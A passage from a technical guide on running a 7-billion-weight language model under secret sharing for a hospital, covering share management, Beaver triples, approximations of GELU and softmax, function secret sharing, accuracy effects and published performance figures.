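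The draft also mixes a label that includes the output's purpose into each expansion, so the same seed produces unrelated numbers for different purposes. The vendor should include the model version and layer name in its labels.

On a 1 Gbit/s line running at full speed, the upload takes the following times.

| Arrangement | Upload with full shares | Upload with seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two outside servers | 112 GB, 15 minutes | 56 GB, 7.5 minutes |
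| Three outside servers, replicated | 336 GB, 45 minutes | 112 GB, 15 minutes |
| Vendor runs A, hospital runs B | 56 GB, 7.5 minutes | 32 bytes, no noticeable time |

The last row is the hospital's case. The vendor keeps the full-length share on A and sends the hospital a seed drawn independently of the weights, so the hospital receives nothing that depends on the model. B still needs room for the 56 GB of numbers generated from the seed, or has to regenerate them as needed.

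The drawback of a seed is that an employee could write its 32 bytes on a slip of paper, whereas copying 56 GB would take time and a storage device.

### One sharing, many queries

The servers can reuse the weight shares for the next note, or for a note from another hospital, because the computation doesn't change them. Dong and colleagues describe the computation as a chain in which the servers start each layer with shares of the weights and of the previous layer's output, and end it with shares of the new output. Stricter rules apply to reusing the random numbers that hide the weights during multiplication.

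If two outside hosts hold the shares, the vendor can go offline after the upload. In the hospital's arrangement, A has to stay online, but the machine with the original weights doesn't. In *PRICURE* (Jarin, 2021), up to 50 model owners split small image-recognition networks into shares for outside servers. This one-time step took an average of 48 milliseconds per model, much less than the 1.5 seconds each model then added to the response time.

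The analyst shares only the note. They first pad it to a standard length, as Pentyala and colleagues do with their drug descriptions, to hide its real length from the servers. Software on the analyst's machine then splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's number in the vocabulary. The analyst can share these numbers in two ways.

One way to share the text is to turn each token into a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary. Pentyala and colleagues do this with an alphabet of 65 symbols, which keeps the rows short. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so a 100-token note would take 25.6 MB per share. The other way is to share the token numbers, which take only 800 bytes per share, and let the servers compute the rows under MPC. Dong and colleagues chose this because it works with existing models unchanged, although it gives the servers more work.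 Having the servers compute the rows also protects the vendor, because an analyst who supplied them could use arbitrary mixtures of tokens to probe the weights.

Every note needs fresh random numbers. In the earlier example modulo 100, the analyst split the input 5 into 91 for A and 14 for B. If the next input is 8 and the analyst uses 91 again, B gets 17. B can subtract 14 from 17 and learn that the second input is 3 larger than the first. For two notes about the same patient, such differences would show which words had changed.

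At the end, only the analyst should receive both shares of the result, who then adds them and decodes the sum from fixed point. Jarin's system instead sends the shares to a trusted aggregator, which combines the answers of several models and adds noise before passing on the result. This helps protect the models' training data, but it also lets the aggregator see the answers, which the hospital wants to keep from everyone.

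### Looking after the shares

The vendor should check each server's identity and encrypt each share so that only the intended server can open it, because an impostor posing as both outside hosts would get the whole model. The vendor should also sign a list of the pieces and their checksums, along with the model version and the number of fractional bits. A commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them, makes it possible to check later that the servers are using the right model.

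Each server should get checksums only for its own shares. If the operator of an outside server A also had the checksum of server B's share, it could test whether the vendor's model was a copy of some open model. It would subtract A's share from the open model's encoded weights and check whether the result had the same checksum as B's share. With replicated shares, the two servers that hold each share should compare checksums, since differences between their copies would ruin the answers.

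Shares may sit on disks for years, which gives a thief time to steal one from A in January and the other from B in June. Refreshing the shares between the thefts makes the stolen pair useless. In the earlier example, A holds 62 and B holds 45, which add up to 7 modulo 100. To refresh them, the servers agree on a random number, say 30. A adds it and gets 92, and B subtracts it and gets 15. The new shares still add up to 7 modulo 100, but a thief who combines A's old 62 with B's new 15 gets 77.

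For a whole model, the servers can agree on a new seed and expand it into 7 billion such numbers, so the refresh needs almost no traffic. The refresh only works if both servers destroy their old shares and the seeds that could recreate them, including those in backups. An intruder still inside A during the refresh also sees the new seed and can update the stolen share. The servers should therefore refresh regularly, and again after removing an intruder. In the hospital's arrangement, the vendor can split the original weights into shares again and send B a new seed.

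The vendor has to share each new model version using new random numbers. If only a few layers have changed, it can share just the differences, which the servers add to their existing shares, but this reveals which layers changed. Both servers also have to switch versions at the same moment, because shares from different versions add up to noise. Each query should therefore carry a version number, and the servers should keep the old version until they finish the queries that use it.

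### Withdrawing the model

The vendor can't force a server to delete its share. The operator may have kept copies, and a signed statement of deletion doesn't prove otherwise. With two servers, the weights can't be recovered once one server has deleted every copy of its share, but with replicated sharing among three servers, two have to do so.

A right to refuse queries partly makes up for this. Both servers have to take part in every run, so the vendor can end the service by switching off A, whatever the hospital keeps on B. If outside hosts hold the shares, the vendor can require them to run only queries it has approved with a signature. It could sign approvals in batches so that it doesn't have to be online for each query, and could use them to enforce query limits. This works only if at least one host follows the rule. Refusing queries can't stop two hosts from combining copies of their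 shares that they have kept, or undo what analysts have learned from earlier answers.

The hospital should also consider this right, since the vendor could use it during a price dispute. The contract should set a notice period.

### Common mistakes

Overflow produces isolated, wildly wrong values. With 26 fractional bits, a sum of 2,500 before truncation wraps around to −1,596. This happens only when an intermediate result is unusually large, so most notes give sensible results and a few give nonsense. Failed truncation looks similar, but it usually disappears when the servers run the same note again with new random numbers, whereas overflow recurs.

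Wrong scaling causes more regular errors. If the vendor uses 12 fractional bits and the analyst uses 16, the input is 16 times too large. A mistake with the constants that some layers add to their products is harder to spot. Before truncation, the products have a scale of 2^24, so a constant encoded at 2^12 counts for only 1/4,096 of its proper value. The model's answers are then worse but still plausible. To find such mistakes, the vendor can run one layer at a time on a known input and compare the result with the ordinary model's. If the result is off by a constant power of two, the cause is almost always wrong scaling.

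Reused randomness doesn't affect the answers, so ordinary tests won't find it. A server's operator can look for it by subtracting one stored share from another, such as the old model version's share from the new one's. With fresh random numbers, the differences spread over the whole range up to 2^64. If many are zero or close to it, the vendor has used the same random numbers twice, and the operator can see from the differences how the weights changed.

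The computation also runs normally if one cloud administrator has access to both shares. This can easily happen when a contractor sets up both servers from one account, or when both organisations send their backups to the same storage company. The vendor and the hospital have to compare lists of everyone who can log in to each server, restore its backups or change its software, and no name should be on both lists.

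## Running the model's layers on shared values

Once the servers hold shares of both the weights and a note, they can start on the model's first layer. Most of the arithmetic in a transformer layer is multiplying data by weight matrices. Non-linear steps come between these products. Softmax turns relevance scores into proportions that add up to 1. An activation function such as GELU passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to almost zero. Layer normalisation rescales each token's numbers to a common spread. These steps take little time in ordinary computation, but on shares they often take longer than the matrix products.

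### Multiplying two secrets with a Beaver triple

In the earlier example modulo 100, the servers could not multiply the weight 7 by the input 5, because two of the four partial products needed one number from each server. A Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver, solves this. Before the note arrives, the dealer draws two random numbers, say *a* = 20 and *b* = 31. It computes their product *c*, which is 620, or 20 modulo 100, and splits all three numbers into shares.

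| | Server A's share | Server B's share | Secret value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight *w* | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| Input *x* | 91 | 14 | 5 |
| *a* | 73 | 47 | 20 |
| *b* | 58 | 73 | 31 |
| *c* = *ab* | 36 | 84 | 20 |

Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *w*, and its share of *b* from its share of *x*. Server A gets 89 and 33, and server B gets 98 and 41. They exchange these results and add the matching ones, which gives both servers *w* − *a* = 87 and *x* − *b* = 74. Neither server has the full value of *a* or *b*, so 87 is equally compatible with every possible weight, and 74 with every possible input.

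Since *w* is *a* + 87 and *x* is *b* + 74, their product is

*wx* = *ab* + 87*b* + 74*a* + 87 × 74.

The servers hold shares of *ab*, *a* and *b*, and both know the differences, 87 and 74. Server A computes 36 + 87 × 58 + 74 × 73 + 87 × 74, which is 22 modulo 100. Server B leaves out the last term, because it must be counted only once, and computes 84 + 87 × 73 + 74 × 47, which is 13 modulo 100. The two results are shares of 35, the correct product. If a server sent a false difference, the result would be wrong and the error would go undetected unless the shares carried authentication tags.

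### Masking the weights only once

The same derivation works for matrices, as Knott and colleagues point out. Italic capitals below are matrices, so *A* is a mask, not server A. To multiply a weight matrix *W* by an input *X*, the servers use random matrices *A* and *B* and their product *C*, and they open *W* − *A* and *X* − *B*.

These two openings differ greatly in size. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, a typical weight matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so *W* − *A* has 16.8 million entries and takes up 134 MB at 8 bytes per entry. For a single token, *X* − *B* has 4,096 entries and takes up 33 KB.

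Fortunately, the weights stay the same from one query to the next. The servers can open *W* − *A* once, when the vendor installs the model, and keep the result, which we can call *E*. For each query, the dealer supplies a fresh *B* and shares of the new product *AB*, and the servers open only *X* − *B*. Because both know *E*, the formula also becomes shorter:

*WX* = *EX* + *A*(*X* − *B*) + *C*.

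Each server multiplies *E* by its share of *X*, and its share of *A* by the opened *X* − *B*. With the numbers above, this gives 87 × 5 + 20 × 74 + 20 = 1,935, which is again 35 modulo 100. For the whole 7-billion-weight model, each server sends 56 GB to the other once. After that, each multiplication by the weights requires opening only the small *X* − *B*.

Reusing *A* is safe as long as it only hides the same *W*. Suppose the vendor updates the model, changing the weight from 7 to 9, but keeps the mask at 20. The servers opened 87 for the old version and open 89 for the new one, so both can see that the weight has risen by 2. The hospital, which runs server B, would learn exactly how every weight had changed. If the old version was an open model that the vendor then trained further, the hospital could add the changes to the open weights to get the complete new model. Each version therefore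 needs a new *A* and another exchange of 56 GB.

For the same reason, *B* has to be new for every input. Otherwise, the servers could subtract one opened note from another. In FuseFSS, Ma and colleagues apply this rule to every intermediate value by giving each number in each array its own random mask.

### Multiplying with three servers

PUMA, the system that ran LLaMA-7B on three servers, uses replicated sharing, in which each server holds two of a value's three shares, so it can multiply shared values without Beaver triples. Suppose the vendor splits the weight 7 into 62, 20 and 25, as before, and the analyst splits the input 5 into 91, 40 and 74. Server 1 holds the first and second shares of each, server 2 the second and third, and server 3 the third and first.

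Each server adds up the three partial products it can compute:

- Server 1: 62 × 91 + 20 × 91 + 62 × 40, which is 42 modulo 100
- Server 2: 20 × 40 + 25 × 40 + 20 × 74, which is 80
- Server 3: 25 × 74 + 62 × 74 + 25 × 91, which is 13

The three results add up to 135, or 35 modulo 100, but each server has only one share of the product, not two. To restore the overlap, each server must pass its result to a neighbour. The bare result could reveal something about the inputs, so the servers first add random numbers that sum to zero modulo 100, such as 17, 51 and 32. This turns the results into 59, 31 and 45. Server 1 sends 59 to server 3, server 2 sends 31 to server 1, and server 3 sends 45 to server 2. Each server then holds two shares of 35 in the usual pattern and can start the next multiplication.

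For a matrix product, each server adds up its partial products before sending anything, so it sends one number per entry of the result, however large the matrices are. The servers don't open anything derived from the weights, so there is no mask to replace when the vendor updates the model. The method needs more than two computing parties, so the hospital and the vendor can't run it by themselves.

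### Truncation after each product

Multiplying two fixed-point numbers doubles the number of fractional bits, so the servers have to remove the extra ones. Each server can shorten its own share without exchanging messages, but this method occasionally fails badly, as the previous section described, and makes a tiny rounding error even when it works.

The random shares decide whether the method rounds up or down. With the modulus 1,000 again, if the servers divide a secret 75 by 10, the true value is 7.5, but the method gives 8 if the shares are 620 and 455, and 7 if they are 628 and 447. With 16 fractional bits, the two possible results differ by only 0.000015, but the same note can still produce slightly different numbers each time the servers run it. When two words are nearly tied, that difference may change the answer.

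With more than two parties, shortening each share separately fails far more often, because the shares can add up to several times the modulus. In Knott and colleagues' method, the parties therefore compute shares of the number of times the sum has passed the modulus, then use them to correct the result.

Exact truncation avoids the failures but requires the servers to exchange messages. When Ma and colleagues measured BERT-base, their system spent 204 milliseconds on truncation and 160 on softmax. A vendor that counts only the model's own operations will underestimate the running time.

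### Finding the sign of a secret

The simplest activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The choice depends only on the input's sign, but a server can't work out the sign from its share of the input.

Modulo 100, the numbers 0 to 49 can stand for themselves and 50 to 99 for negative numbers. Suppose server B holds 45. If server A holds 62, the secret is 7, which is positive. If server A holds 12, the secret is 57, which stands for −43. The sign depends on both shares, including whether their sum reaches 100, and the servers have to work out the sign without showing each other their shares.

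One way is bit decomposition. Each server writes its share in binary and splits every bit into two random-looking bits, one for each server. The servers then add the two binary numbers using these shared bits. They can do part of the addition without communicating, because each server can combine its own bits by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if two bits differ. Computing the carries takes AND operations, each of which uses up a one-bit Beaver triple and requires the servers to communicate. Passing the carry along one digit at a time would take about 64 rounds of messages for a 64-bit number. Knott and colleagues instead combine the carries in a tree, which takes six rounds with two servers.

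The leading bit of the sum is 1 if the secret is negative and 0 if it isn't. The servers use a random bit from the dealer to turn this bit back into an ordinary shared number. They then subtract it from 1 and multiply the input by the result to get the ReLU.

The servers can compare fewer bits if they assume that values lie in a limited range. Liu and colleagues did this with a technique called HummingBird. Together with a better comparison protocol, it made ReLU 5.4 times as fast as in the original CRYPTEN library. They assumed values between -2^32 and 2^32 and saw no errors, but a value outside that range would get the wrong sign.

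### Why the non-linear steps take so long

A matrix product takes one exchange of messages, however many multiplications it contains. Non-linear functions require a series of comparisons and multiplications, many of which must wait for the previous result. A model with LLaMA-7B's dimensions also has to compute its activation function about 352,000 times per token.

Earlier studies of transformers in CRYPTEN found that either matrix products or finding the maximum inside softmax took the most time. Liu and colleagues made these parts much faster, then measured again. In three of the four networks they tested, approximating non-linear functions then took at least 72.8% of the time. In the two transformers among them, GELU accounted for 34.5% to 44.5%, and the exponential function inside softmax for 26.5% to 31.4%.

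Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SecDTD*, found a similar shift when a user and a model provider run BERT-base together, with homomorphic encryption for the matrix products. The three large matrix products after attention make up 73% of the work in the ordinary model but 34% in the private version, while softmax grows from a small share to a large one.

An ordinary program saves time by skipping work it doesn't need. Servers computing on shares have to evaluate both branches of every "if" and select one with a secret bit, because skipping a branch would reveal to them which way the decision went. Cai and colleagues describe a similar leak in systems that drop unimportant tokens partway through the model. If the number of dropped tokens depends on the text, that number can serve as a fingerprint of the text. Their own system always drops half of the tokens and hides which half. It chooses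 them before softmax, so softmax has fewer tokens to process. The system ran BERT up to 4.47 times as fast without losing accuracy.

Some systems avoid much of this work by revealing intermediate values in shuffled order, which protects them less well than keeping them in shares. Systems that keep everything in shares need an efficient way to compute nonlinear functions.

### Tracing one GELU evaluation

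GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal random number is smaller than it. GELU(2), for example, is 2 × 0.977, or 1.9545. The servers can't compute this probability directly, but they can compute polynomials. Dong and colleagues noticed that the curve is nearly flat below −4 and nearly a straight line above 3, so PUMA only needs curved pieces in between:

- below −4, the result is 0
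- from −4 to −1.95, it is a polynomial F₀ of degree 3
- from −1.95 to 3, it is a polynomial F₁ of degree 6
- above 3, it is *x* itself

With coefficients rounded to four decimal places, F₁(*x*) = 0.0018*x*⁶ − 0.0377*x*⁴ + 0.3603*x*² + 0.5*x* + 0.0085. The largest error over the whole curve is about 0.014, and the average error is below 0.0017.

Suppose the secret input *x* is 2. PUMA uses 18 fractional bits, so the servers hold shares of 2 × 2^18, or 524,288. They first test whether *x* is below −4, below −1.95 and above 3. All three answers are no, but the servers only get shares of the answers. They combine these with XOR to get shares of three selection bits, one for each piece except the zero piece. The bit for F₁ is 1 and the other two are 0.

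Next, the servers compute shares of the powers *x*² = 4, *x*³ = 8, *x*⁴ = 16 and *x*⁶ = 64, truncating after each multiplication. They multiply these by the public coefficients and add the results to evaluate both polynomials. F₁(2) is 1.9625. F₀(2) is −1.9105, which is meaningless because 2 lies outside that piece's range, but the servers have to compute it anyway.

Finally, they multiply each candidate by its selection bit and add the results: 0 × (−1.9105) + 1 × 1.9625 + 0 × 2 = 1.9625. This is 0.008 more than the true value. Every server has shares of the result, but nothing it holds reveals which piece of the curve the result came from.

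### Function secret sharing

Function secret sharing (FSS) replaces most of these messages with work done in advance. The dealer splits a function into two keys, one for each server. Given a public input, each server uses its key to compute a share of the function's value without contacting the other. The input here is secret, so the servers first add a random mask to it and reveal the sum to each other.

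Suppose the secret is 5 and the mask is 55, so both servers see 60. They need to test whether the secret is below 50. The dealer chose the mask, so it can work out in advance that the answer is yes whenever the public number is from 55 to 99 or from 0 to 4. It could list the answer for each of the hundred possible public numbers, split each answer into two random-looking bits, and give each server a list containing one bit from each pair. Each server would look up entry 60 in its list, and the two bits would be shares of "yes". Neither list would reveal anything by itself.

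For 64-bit numbers, such a list would have 2^64 entries. FSS compresses each list into a short key from which the server can compute any entry it needs. The comparison then takes one exchange of messages, to open the masked value. Each key works only once, because it is tied to a particular mask and every value needs a new mask.

*A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) describes how SIGMA, a 2024 system that runs GPT models on two servers this way, computes GELU. SIGMA first computes ReLU, then corrects the result using a table of the difference between the two functions for inputs from −4 to 4. For an input of 2, ReLU gives 2 and the difference is 0.0455, so the result is 1.9545. The difference is the same for an input and its negative, such as 2 and −2, so the table only needs to cover one side of zero.

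SIGMA's designers wrote a separate protocol for each non-linear function. This makes it easy to introduce mistakes, Ma and colleagues argue, especially where masked numbers wrap around the modulus. Their FuseFSS is a compiler, a program that generates these protocols from a short description. The description divides the range of inputs into intervals and gives a low-degree polynomial for each, along with any yes-or-no questions the function depends on. Whatever the function, the servers then follow the same steps:

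1. They open the masked input.
2. With one set of keys, each server computes shares of the answers to all the yes-or-no questions.
3. With another, each server looks up shares of the coefficients for the interval that contains the secret.
4. They evaluate the polynomial on shares, using Beaver triples.

ReLU has two intervals. The lookup returns a slope of 1 for non-negative inputs and 0 for negative ones, and the servers multiply the input by this secret slope. GELU uses more intervals and longer polynomials. PUMA has to evaluate both of its polynomials and discard one, whereas FuseFSS fetches the coefficients it needs and evaluates a single polynomial.

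A server could learn something about the mask from the size of its key. Adding the mask shifts every interval, and the interval that passes the modulus splits in two. If the mask moves a boundary exactly to zero, no interval splits, so the list of intervals is one shorter and the key is smaller. FuseFSS therefore pads all keys for a function to the same size. In a test of one GELU step, padding raised the time from 0.264 to 1.014 milliseconds.

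Ma and colleagues replaced SIGMA's protocols with their own and changed nothing else. On five BERT and GPT models, this cut the time of the online phase by 19% to 33%, traffic by 9% to 16%, and key size by 20% to 24%. On BERT-base, GELU took 42.5 milliseconds, down from 212 milliseconds with SIGMA. Both systems used the same approximations, so the gains didn't come from using less accurate ones.

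The benefit was smaller for models of the hospital's size. On LLaMA-7B, FuseFSS was 1.09 times as fast as SIGMA with 16 tokens of input and 1.22 times as fast with 64.

### Softmax and layer normalisation

Softmax takes a row of scores, raises *e* to the power of each, and divides each result by their sum. To keep the numbers small, the servers first find the largest score and subtract it from all of them. They can find it with a knockout tournament, which takes seven rounds of comparisons for 100 scores, or compare every score with every other at once, which takes fewer rounds of messages but about a hundred times as many comparisons. FuseFSS doesn't speed up the comparison protocol itself, and finding the maximum takes almost half of its softmax time on BERT-base.

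For the exponential, most systems start from the formula

e^*x* ≈ (1 + *x*/2^*t*)^(2^*t*).

The servers approximate *e*^*x* by dividing *x* by 2^*t*, adding 1, and squaring the result *t* times. For *x* = −1, the true value is 0.3679. Five squarings give 0.3621 and eight give 0.3672.

The formula gives huge values for very negative inputs, when the right answer is practically zero. With *t* = 8 and *x* = −600, the number in brackets is −1.34375, and squaring it eight times gives about 7 × 10^32. A token that the model should ignore would therefore outweigh all the others, if the number did not overflow first. Liu and colleagues found that BERT produces inputs below −512, and that the default settings of both CRYPTEN and SecretFlow-SPU, the software on which PUMA runs, ruined BERT's output. Comparing each input with a threshold and returning zero below it fixes the problem, but made the exponential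 48% slower in their tests. PUMA sets the threshold at −14, where the true value is already too small for 18 fractional bits, and then needs only five squarings.

Next, the servers divide by the sum *s*. They start with a guess *y* for its reciprocal and repeatedly replace *y* with *y*(2 − *sy*). If *s* is 4 and the first guess is 0.3, the next guesses are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.2499994, which approach 0.25. The first guess has to lie between 0 and 2/*s*, or the method fails. PUMA computes this reciprocal once per row and multiplies every entry by it, which takes much less work than a separate division for each entry.

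Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a token's numbers and divides by a measure of their spread, which involves a square root. The servers can easily compute averages on shares. To divide by the spread, they use a similar guessing formula that approximates 1 divided by the square root directly, so they don't have to compute the root and the division separately.

Some layers need more accurate approximations than others. When Liu and colleagues used a very crude approximation of the exponential in a single softmax of an image-recognition transformer, accuracy fell by 0.68% if the softmax was in the second layer and by 4.2% if it was in the fourth. Since such differences are hard to guess, their compiler tries many combinations and keeps the fastest one that is accurate enough. It runs these trials on an ordinary GPU without secret sharing. The vendor could do the same, because it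 has the original weights.

### Generating text

A language model starts by looking up each token in its embedding table, which has a row of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. The servers must not see which row they are looking up. In PUMA, they compare the shared token number with every possible token number, which produces the row of zeros with a single 1 described earlier. They then multiply this row by the shared table. With LLaMA's vocabulary, a 100-token note requires 3.2 million of these comparisons.

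*Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (Garimella, Neda and colleagues, 2025) reports that most private transformer systems assume the user has already looked up the tokens' embeddings, although the embedding table is part of the model. In GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, nearly a third of all the weights. A vendor that wants to keep its whole model secret should check whether a system's published speed includes the lookup.

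In the attention step, the model compares each token with the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers per token, the key and the value. Ordinary software caches these to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The servers can do the same with shares, appending the new token's shares after each step. With LLaMA-7B's dimensions, each server stores about 2.1 MB per token, or 210 MB for a 100-token note. Together, the two caches could reveal the note, so both servers should delete theirs after finishing the answer.

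The shortcut used for the fixed weights also works for the cache. A key doesn't change once the servers have computed it, so they can open it under a mask once and reuse the masked version for every later token of the same answer. The dealer has to keep that mask until the answer is complete and supply fresh masks for the new token's side of each product. Softmax still takes more computation as the text grows. After 100 tokens, producing one more takes about 100,000 exponentials across all the layers.

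At the end of each step, the model has a score for every entry in the vocabulary. If it always chooses the highest, the servers hold another knockout tournament, with 15 rounds for 32,000 scores. In Knott and colleagues' version, the tournament produces a row of shared bits with a single 1 in the winner's position. The servers can multiply this row by the embedding table to start the next step, which lets them skip the 32,000 comparisons. They can also compute shares of the winner's number and send them to the analyst, who learns the word but not the other scores.

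Many models choose the next word at random, giving more likely words a better chance. The servers can do this by generating a shared random number between 0 and 1 that neither of them knows. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The servers test whether the random number is below each total. If the number is 0.6, they get the shared bits 0, 1 and 1. Subtracting each bit from the one after it leaves a 1 only at the second word, which is the word chosen.

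An ordinary model stops when it produces a special end marker. The servers can't see the marker, and revealing when it appears would also reveal the length of the answer. If the hospital has asked for fixed-length answers, the servers run the agreed number of steps, and the analyst's software discards everything after the marker.

### What approximation does to the answers

Careful approximations change a model's results on standard tests very little. Dong and colleagues compared PUMA with ordinary computation on three BERT-type models, and no score differed by more than 0.011 on a scale with a maximum of 1. For three GPT-2 models, they measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and the largest rise was from 10.142 to 10.161. Ma and colleagues made 13 such comparisons for FuseFSS, and the changes ranged from a loss of 0.25 percentage points to a gain of 0.59.

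Other systems gain speed by replacing the functions with much simpler ones. MPCFormer (2023) replaces GELU with 0.125*x*² + 0.25*x* + 0.5. The two functions differ greatly outside a narrow range of inputs.

| Input | True GELU | PUMA | MPCFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.0001 | 0.0006 | 1.5 |
| −2 | −0.0455 | −0.0449 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0085 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.9545 | 1.9625 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.9999 | 4 | 3.5 |
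| 10 | 10 | 10 | 15.5 |

A model trained with GELU won't work properly with such a replacement, so its owner has to retrain it. *SecFormer* (2024) replaces the exponential in softmax with a square but approximates GELU closely, using comparisons and a series of sine functions.

Dong and colleagues, whose system competes with MPCFormer, object that retraining is difficult for anyone with little data and may not restore the lost accuracy. They also criticise MPCFormer for measuring its speed with another kind of normalisation instead of layer normalisation. When they made that swap in an ordinary BERT model, its score on a grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, which is no better than guessing.

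A model owner can go further and remove GELU entirely. Garimella and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch without it, for use with homomorphic encryption. Multiplying by two matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by their product, so they could also merge each pair of matrices that GELU had separated into a single smaller one. The time for this part of a layer fell from 62 seconds to 5.4, but perplexity rose from 2.688 to 3.342, a far larger increase than PUMA's.

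Close approximations are a better choice than retraining unless they prove too slow. The vendor has the training data and could afford to retrain, but the hospital chose this model because it did well on drug reactions, and retraining would produce a different model that someone would have to test again.

Even then, a protected model with good average scores can give a different answer from the original on individual notes. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2024), in *MPCDIFF*, tested three software libraries, including CRYPTEN, for such inputs. They made small changes to ordinary test inputs and kept the changes that increased the difference between the protected and original models' outputs. Out of 135,000 altered inputs, they found 1,055 that the original model classified correctly and the protected one did not. The models were small networks for recognising handwritten digits and making predictions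 about bank customers, so the rate for a language model could be quite different.

The two versions gave different answers on 111 of the 12,000 inputs, or almost 1%, even before the searches altered them. Pang and colleagues trace the differences to the approximated functions and to rounding, since they used only 12 fractional bits. Errors from either source pass from layer to layer, and matter most when the model's top answers would have had nearly equal scores without them.

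An attacker can exploit this too. Pang and colleagues used standard methods to find 100 slightly altered images that fooled a protected model. Of these, 57 did not fool the original, so a vendor that had tested only the original for such weaknesses would have missed them.

Raising the number of fractional bits to between 15 and 17 helped most of the models without adding traffic. Pang and colleagues also identified the neurons with the largest errors and gave only those a more accurate approximation. After both changes, the same attack on the digit model found 19 images instead of 100, and all but 3 of them also fooled the original model.

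In the hospital's case, only the vendor can run this kind of search, because it requires comparison with the original model. The vendor should run it on invented notes before the service starts, focusing on notes for which "yes" and "no" get similar scores. It should repeat the search after every change to the weights, the number of fractional bits or the approximations.

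## Estimating time, data traffic and storage

Before the vendor offers the hospital a service, both need to know how long one note will take, how much data will pass between the servers, and how much has to be ready in advance. The running time has three parts:

time ≈ local computation + traffic ÷ bandwidth + rounds × round-trip time.

A round is an exchange of messages that the servers must finish before they can continue. The round-trip time is the time it takes for a message to reach the other server and a reply to come back. *EncFormer* (2026), a system in which a user and a model provider run a small language model together, uses these terms to choose between secret sharing and homomorphic encryption for each step.

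The estimate also includes offline material, such as the single-use Beaver triples and function secret sharing (FSS) keys that the servers must receive and store before the note arrives.

### Local networks and long distances

With FuseFSS, Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds and 0.89 GB of traffic for a 128-token input to BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers and about 110 million weights. They projected 3.36 seconds on a network with 1 GB/s and a 0.5 ms round trip, and 9.94 seconds on one with 400 MB/s and a 4 ms round trip. Fitting the formula to these two projections gives about 1,500 round trips and 1.7 seconds that don't depend on the network. The hospital can use these estimates to work out the time on its own line.

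| | Local network (1 GB/s, 0.5 ms) | Long distance (100 Mbit/s, 80 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Local computation | 1.7 s | 1.7 s |
| Moving 0.89 GB | 0.9 s | 71 s |
| 1,500 round trips | 0.7 s | 120 s |
| Total | 3.4 s | 193 s |

Faster processors help on the local network, where computation takes the most time, but hardly matter over the long distance. There, a line with ten times the bandwidth would cut the total to about 129 seconds, though more bandwidth could not bring it below the 120 seconds of waiting. The servers can spread that waiting over many notes by processing them together, because a batch needs about as many rounds as a single note.

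The same pattern appears in individual steps. In a test of EncFormer on BERT-base, the GELU activation function took 3.4 seconds on a local network and 30 seconds on a 100 Mbit/s connection with an 80 ms round trip. The matrix products took the same time on both because the server computes them under homomorphic encryption without exchanging messages.

Offline material can be a tighter limit than any of these. FuseFSS uses up 13.7 GB of keys for each BERT-base input. The dealer needs only 1.1 seconds to generate them, but sending them over the 100 Mbit/s line would take 18 minutes. The keys can arrive overnight if the hospital has three notes a day, but if notes arrive continuously, the servers can process only one every 18 minutes, however fast the online phase is.

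### Why published speeds are hard to compare

The vendor would like to use published figures to pick the fastest system. In an October 2026 audit of 62 systems, Das and colleagues tested whether such comparisons are fair. They checked each of the 1,891 possible pairs on eight points: what the systems protect, the attackers and parties they assume, the workload, how closely they follow the original model, what resource use they count, whether they average over a batch, the network, and whether the papers report enough to judge.

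Only 395 pairs of systems had compatible workloads. Requiring both systems to follow the original model equally closely left 277, and requiring the same protection, threat model and way of counting resource use left 58. Only one pair, NEXUS and Euston, passed all eight checks. Both are based on homomorphic encryption, and they passed because one was a reimplementation of the other. Even these two papers differ on whether to count the user's preparatory work in the total time.

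Poor reporting explains only part of this. If every missing detail counted in a pair's favour, 93 pairs, or about 5%, would pass. Das and colleagues also looked for the causes of each system's reported improvement. Better cryptography contributed in 49 of the 62 papers, but always alongside another change, such as a different model, different hardware or a different way of counting resource use.

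Some of these labels depend on judgement. A language model that reread the papers agreed with the auditors on the main cause of improvement in 60% of cases, but on whether a paper reports its communication rounds in only 16%. Papers sometimes give rounds for single components and not for the whole run, which makes it hard to estimate from published figures how long a run would take over a long-distance connection.

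### How large a model anyone has run

In the audit, the largest model run under full cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. SIGMA, the FSS system that FuseFSS builds on, set the 2024 record, and no audited system had passed it by July 2026, when Das and colleagues stopped collecting papers. Ordinary models had reached about a trillion weights by 2025.

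Das and colleagues set aside two larger results. FLUTE ran a 70-billion-weight model but encrypted only part of it. CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion weights, but only about 2.8 billion are active for any one token. Even the remaining results are not directly comparable, since the 2023 figure covers the whole run and the 2024 figure covers only the online phase. The hospital's 7-billion-weight model is within the range researchers have tested, but a vendor with a 70-billion-weight model would have to rely on projections.

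The audit gives measurements and projections for SIGMA, PUMA, NEXUS and BumbleBee, a two-party system that combines MPC with homomorphic encryption. The figures are for one generated token, except SIGMA's, which are for one pass through the model.

| System and conditions | Measured, 7 to 13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two servers and a dealer, GPUs, online phase only | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s, 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of keys | 384 s, 188 GB, plus 4.9 TB of keys |
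| PUMA: whole run, 20 Gbit/s local network | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee: whole run, ordinary processors | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |
| NEXUS: four A100 GPUs, average over 32 queries | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS: one query alone | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

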